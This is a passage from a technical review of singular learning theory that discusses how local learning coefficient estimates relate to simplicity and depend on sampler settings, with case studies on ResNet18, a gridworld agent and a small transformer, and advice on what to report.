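All these lengths assume that the receiver already has the model. Lau and colleagues show how much this matters with the one-parameter regression model from the first section,

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1.

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. By any ordinary standard, f₁ is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. That program is very short for f₁, while a program for f₂ has to contain the whole table.

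The excess loss is proportional to (1 − w⁸)² if f₁ is the true function and to w¹⁶ if f₂ is. The constant of proportionality is 1 in the table.

| True function | λ | Values of w with excess loss below 10⁻⁶ | Bits to pick them out | Bits for the next halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁, identity | 1/2 | 0.999875 to 1 | 13.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, lookup table | 1/16 | 0 to 0.42 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

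The lookup table takes fewer bits to describe than the identity function because the sender and receiver already have the table as part of the model. The 1.2 bits encode only the instruction to use it. A uniform prior on w likewise gives the lookup table's region about 3,400 times the probability of the identity function's.

Troiani and Murfet show where the bits needed for the table reappear when the model must also be described. They study the Solomonoff distribution M, which gives a string the probability that a universal computer would output it when fed random bits. Strings with short programs are likely under M, so −log M is a description length that does not depend on any one statistical model.

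They write a single program that imitates Bayesian learning for a given model. It uses random bits to choose a small cell of parameter space, with probabilities set by the prior, and generates each data point from the parameter at the cell's centre. Before generating point number t it shrinks the cell, if necessary, until log-probabilities inside differ from those at the centre by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or 1.6 nats, however long the program runs. Its probability for any data set is therefore within a factor of about 5 of the marginal likelihood. Under Watanabe's conditions, it follows that

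−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term.

The bounded term includes the length of the program, including its description of the model. If the lookup table contains a million random bits, the bounded term is at least about 693,000 nats, while λ log n at n = 1,000,000 is 0.9 nats if f₂ is true and 6.9 nats if f₁ is true. The result is only an upper bound, and it can be very loose. If f₁ is true, a short program that omits the table gives a far shorter description.

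### Skalse's objection

Neural networks can fit random labels, so for any training set they can represent many functions that fit it but predict badly. Training nevertheless tends to find functions that predict well. One possible explanation is that learning favours simple solutions, meaning those with a low λ. *Patterning* (2026), for example, describes Bayesian inference as preferring simpler solutions, as measured by the LLC.

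Skalse (2023) objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that this explains nothing about generalization. The theorem that the posterior favours low λ holds for every model that meets its conditions, including models that generalize badly. Skalse constructs one with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to four. Its parameters are arranged so that it tends to learn an implausible polynomial when a much simpler one fits the data equally well. If "simple" only means "low λ", saying that the model prefers simple solutions is a tautology. Explaining why neural networks do better would require facts about their priors and about which functions their parameters represent.

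*Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the point more generally. Every predictor corresponds to some way of assigning description lengths, so one can describe any predictor as biased towards simplicity.

Lau and colleagues accept the objection and offer the w⁸ model partly in response to it. They add that the model is contrived, because its parameter only blends two ready-made functions. A neural network's weights seem to them more like source code, since they determine the algorithm the network runs. They suggest that for such models the LLC might be partly independent of the architecture, and leave this question for future work.

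Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the paper, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Murfet says the theory only reduces this question to explaining why the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation are small in those cases. Skalse agreed that the reduction is relevant and expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but says the theory does not establish that connection.

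Another commenter pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity is also relative, because it depends on the choice of programming language. That dependence is much weaker, because any general-purpose language can simulate any other, so switching languages changes the complexity of every function by at most a fixed amount. No such bound can hold for λ across all models, since exchanging f₁ and f₂ in the w⁸ model reverses their order.

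For particular architectures, the claim that low λ means simple can be tested against an independent standard of simplicity. Deep linear networks pass such a test when the standard is the rank of the input-output matrix. In the earlier comparison, 2λ was lower for true matrices of lower rank in the ten-layer network but not in the one-layer network, although both networks can compute exactly the same functions. The preference for low rank therefore comes from the architecture, as Skalse's argument requires, and is not a matter of definition.

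Low λ need not mean a short algorithm, even in a neural network. A comment on *Simple versus short* notes that a network can also gain low-loss volume by correcting its own errors. If extra machinery damps small errors, so that an error of w in some weight changes the output by only w², the loss rises as w⁴ instead of w². That weight then contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, even though the extra machinery makes the algorithm longer.

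All of this concerns Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Even for Bayesian learning, nobody has shown that a uniform prior over a realistic network's weights resembles a prior over programs. *From SLT to AIT* conjectures that it does, in the sense that the network should predict as well as any program with limited time and memory, up to a penalty for the program's length and a fixed overhead for simulating a computer. The conjecture is probably false for arbitrary models, since families of polynomials cannot simulate a computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but the post reports that proving the conjecture for them was harder than expected.

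## Comparing estimates between models and checkpoints

Nobody knows the true LLC of an ordinary image classifier or language model, so we cannot check a single estimate against it. Lau and colleagues find estimates useful mainly for comparing models that share a context, such as two networks that differ only in learning rate.

A comparison can be sound even when both estimates are biased, if the biases are similar. But the bias depends on the curvatures around each network, and these usually differ. Suppose that network A has 100 directions with curvature 1 and network B has 150 directions with curvature 0.001, so that their LLCs are 50 and 75. With γ = 1 and an exact sampler, the estimates are 49.5 and 6.8 at nβ = 100, and 50 and 74 at nβ = 100,000. Both networks have the same settings each time, but only the estimates at nβ = 100,000 are in the right order. A fair comparison requires identical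 settings, but even then the network with the lower estimate may have the higher LLC.

### What to hold fixed

The loss and the data define the landscape, so both must be the same for every model compared. If the estimates for a model trained on prose and a model trained on code each use that model's own training data, the difference between the texts affects the result as well as the difference between the models. Using prose for both creates another problem, because the code model is not at a minimum of the loss on prose, and the slope there lowers its estimate. Elliott and colleagues can use one fixed loss for agents trained under different conditions because the best policies are the same under all of those conditions, but this is true of few comparisons.

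The estimate also depends on the level of the training loss, even when the loss looks like zero on a plot. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, doubling its last-layer weights and biases lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 and divides the curvatures in the earlier layers by about 24. The estimate can therefore drop even though none of the predicted labels change.

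Changing **nβ** changes which directions contribute to the estimate. Under the rule β = 1/log n, nβ is 1,086 for 10,000 examples and 8,686 for 100,000. In the earlier example with 11,100 directions of three different curvatures and γ = 1, this increase in nβ raises the estimate from 316 to 541 for the same network.

Too small an nβ can also hide real differences between models. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* obtained an estimate of about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and seed it tried, and concludes that all of these settings lead to the same flat region. With its 256 evaluation points, nβ is 46, so an estimate of 9.5 means that the sampled networks had a mean squared residual of about 0.41, compared with 0.00002 for a trained network. Trained networks could differ in many ways that have no visible effect at a residual of 0.41.

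Raising **γ** has a similar effect to lowering nβ. Keeping γ fixed is not enough to make estimates comparable between networks of different sizes, because the Gaussian allows a network with d weights to move a total distance of about √(d/γ). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* used nβ = 30 and γ = 5 for all its networks and found that the final estimate grew linearly with the number of hidden units, as its formula for the LLC predicts. Other measures that add up contributions from all the weights, such as the trace of the Hessian, could also grow linearly. The formula also predicts the slope, 79 per hidden unit for addition modulo 53. Checking the slope would be a stricter test, but the paper interprets its estimates only up to an unknown scale.

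The same **sampler settings** can produce different errors in different networks. With full gradients and negligible γ, a chain that has settled in a direction with curvature h contributes

½ / (1 − ηnβh/4)

to the estimate, instead of ½. If ηnβh is 0.4 in the steepest directions of one network and 2 in those of another, each such direction contributes 0.56 in the first and 1 in the second. A single step size can therefore exaggerate the difference between a flat network and a sharp one.

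It also helps to use the same random numbers for each estimate. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), whose *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* is the source of the language-model estimates at nβ = 21.7, restarted the random number generator at every checkpoint. This gave each chain the same batches and added noise, which made the curve of estimates smoother. If two estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 14 if they were uncorrelated. But a smooth curve doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because neighbouring checkpoints share the same sampling errors.

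The last condition is the **parameterization**. In the rescaling experiment mentioned earlier, Lau and colleagues adjusted the sampler's step size for each layer by hand, because the plain sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps. The test therefore does not show that the plain sampler is insensitive to rescaling.

Training can unintentionally rescale weights. If a normalization layer makes the network's output independent of a weight vector's length, the gradient g is perpendicular to that vector. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate a then increases the vector's squared length by a²|g|². Larger or noisier steps make the vector grow faster. As explained earlier, this growth can lower the estimate without changing the LLC.

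### ResNet18 on CIFAR-10

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set. In each of three experiments, they varied only one setting of the training algorithm.

| Setting varied | Values | Other settings | Training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 5 values, 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 7 values, 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
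| Momentum | 10 values, 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. Repeating the learning rate and batch size experiments with a momentum of 0.9 gave very similar results.

For each experiment, the researchers chose the sampler settings in one calibration run and used them for every network and checkpoint. They removed only a few negative and diverging estimates by hand, but this could still affect the averages because each setting had only five runs. Removing a negative estimate raises the average, and removing a diverging one usually lowers it.

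The networks in each experiment differed in more than the setting of interest. Because the number of steps was fixed, runs with batches of 16 went through the training data 32 times, while runs with batches of 1,024 went through it 2,048 times. In the first experiment, the highest learning rate was 40 times the lowest, so the networks trained at the highest rate had probably progressed much further by the same step. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, but that could mean 0.01 or 0.0001. The experiments are also not fully independent, since a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effective learning rate by about ten.

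Weight growth is another possible explanation. ResNet18 has normalization layers, and the weights before those layers tend to grow faster with higher learning rates, noisier gradients from small batches and more momentum. All three would then lower the estimates. However, stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small and so should raise the estimates, was also associated with lower estimates. Plotting weight norms alongside the estimates would help to settle this.

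Even if we treat the estimate only as a score at one nβ and γ, all three experiments show that these training choices produce networks whose loss rises less under the sampler's perturbations. This is useful to know even if weight growth causes part of the effect. To call the networks simpler in the sense of singular learning theory, we would also need the estimates to rank them by λ. The short chains respond mainly to curvatures above about 0.36, so lower curvature could produce the same pattern with no difference in λ.

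The link between the estimates and test accuracy is also weaker than it looks, because the training setting could affect each separately. A better test would be to compare runs with identical settings and see whether those with lower estimates have higher accuracy. That would need many more than five seeds.

### An agent in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the runs used for the averages below, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. During training, the agent typically went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it was on the way, and finally took a shortest path to the cheese wherever it was.

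The experiment used 25 trained agents, with estimates made at six checkpoints in each phase. The settings were nβ = 1,000, a localization strength of 200 and five sampling chains of 6,000 steps each. Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average return that the perturbed agents lost. The return is 1 for reaching the cheese immediately and falls by 2% with each further step the agent takes.

| Phase | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Average return lost |
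| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| Towards the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 |
| Towards the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 |

The order of the averages is clear, with standard errors of only about 1, 9 and 17 if the standard deviations describe the spread between agents. But individual estimates overlap. An estimate of 200 is about 1.5 standard deviations from both the second and third means, so we cannot infer an agent's phase from it. The researchers also chose these training conditions because they produced two transitions most often. Under some other conditions, agents skipped the second phase.

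Elliott and colleagues tested for a straight-line relation between the estimate and regret in the 23 runs where they detected all three phases, and rejected it (p = 0.0001). Such a relation would arise if the perturbations reduced every agent to about the same return. Better agents would then lose more return, and the estimate would rise by 1,000 for each unit of regret removed. The test does not rule out a curved relation, so the estimate could still depend on regret alone.

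Two other observations are more convincing. In every run, the estimate gradually declined during the third phase while the policy and its regret barely changed. The researchers also repeated the estimates using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies both have zero regret. The estimate often still showed a spike or a change of slope at the transition, although it varied much more between runs. The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77, with no steps that could explain the jumps.

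The large perturbations limit how the estimates can be interpreted. An exact calculation over all starting positions gives an average return of 0.86 for an optimal agent and 0.49 for an agent that follows the second-phase rule. The agents sampled around an optimal one averaged about 0.53, hardly better than the second-phase rule. An estimate of 329 therefore describes a region that includes agents that perform much worse than the optimal one, far from the limit in which the LLC is defined.

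As a local score, it still supports the conclusion that later policies are more easily damaged by changes to the weights, and that this fragility increases abruptly at the transitions. Other conclusions need actual values of λ. Elliott and colleagues show that a Bayesian learner should switch from a simple policy to a better one after about n\* trajectories, where

n\*/log n\* = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret).

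They use the same reasoning to argue that training may settle on a simple policy with the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner instead of the cheese. The switch would come at about 4,600 trajectories if the last two mean estimates were the true coefficients, and at about 10,000 if the true difference in λ were twice as large. The experiment supports the predicted direction of change, but it cannot test when the switch should happen.

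### A language model during training

Hoogland and colleagues followed a single transformer through training. It had two attention layers and about three million weights, and was trained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. At each checkpoint they ran 20 chains of 200 steps with a step size of 0.001. They smoothed the curve of estimates and placed a boundary wherever its slope was zero or nearly zero, which divided training into five stages.

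| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM1 | 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to focus on the preceding token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, which help to continue a sequence that appeared earlier |
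| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different seeds. In three of those runs, the procedure split the last stage further, but the estimates there are noisy and the researchers draw no conclusion from the split.

The boundaries also depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for counting a slope as nearly zero. Measuring the slope against the logarithm of the training step, as they did, multiplies it by the step number. This does not move a peak or a trough, but it can add or remove a boundary where the curve only flattens.

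The estimate can show when λ peaks and troughs without being equal to λ, as long as it is an increasing function of λ that stays the same at every checkpoint. The stage boundaries also match changes inside the model, which is further evidence that they are meaningful. However, the researchers looked for those changes after finding the stages, which makes a match easier to find. Fixing the list of measurements in advance and applying it to a new model would be a stronger test.

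In a related experiment on a transformer trained to solve regression problems, LLC estimates revealed four boundaries. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measure curvature with less compute, revealed only one of them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* also found that the trace and the LLC estimate diverged in 100 runs. They peaked together before the network generalized, but afterwards the trace rose while the estimate kept falling.

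LM3 is harder to interpret because the estimate fell during that stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the model became simpler, perhaps through interactions between attention heads. This conclusion depends on the estimate following λ. But a nonzero gradient at the checkpoint also lowers the estimate, so an increase in the gradient norm could be mistaken for a simpler model. Recording the gradient norm at each checkpoint would show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

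Even if λ did fall, the trade-off between loss and λ would not explain the stage. If a later region has both a lower loss and a lower λ, the leading terms of the free energy favour it at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner would have no reason to prefer the earlier region first. Hoogland and colleagues describe fully explaining such stages as an open problem.

### What to report

Published settings are often hard to reconstruct. For the language model above, Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in the text and 200 in a table. This may be because their formula for the sampler's update contains γ/2 where the formula for the posterior would require γ. Copying the wrong number into different code would double the intended localization.

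To let another person judge an estimate, a report should state:

- **The network and checkpoint.** Include the training loss, the length of the gradient and the length of the weights, and say how long training lasted in both steps and passes through the data.
- **The loss and data.** Say whether the loss is a sum or a mean over tokens, whether it includes weight decay, and whether the data are the training data. Give the mode of any dropout or normalization layers.
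- **The posterior.** Give n, β and their product, along with γ and the formula in which it appears.
- **The sampler.** Give the exact update rule, step size, batch size, number of chains, chain length and number of discarded steps, and say whether different checkpoints share random seeds.
- **The reference loss.** Say which parameter and data it comes from.
- **The failures.** Give the number of chains removed, the rule for removing them and the result with them left in where that is possible. Show the loss traces of some typical chains.
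- **The spread.** Report the variation between chains separately from the variation between training runs. Running more chains reduces only the first.

The most useful addition is a second set of estimates at a different nβ and a different total chain length ηT. If two networks keep their order, the conclusion depends less on one arbitrary scale. Readers need to know if the order changes. The second set need not take as much compute as the first. Hoogland and colleagues used about 200 GPU hours for the main language-model run, but with fewer chains, each additional run took about two hours on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.
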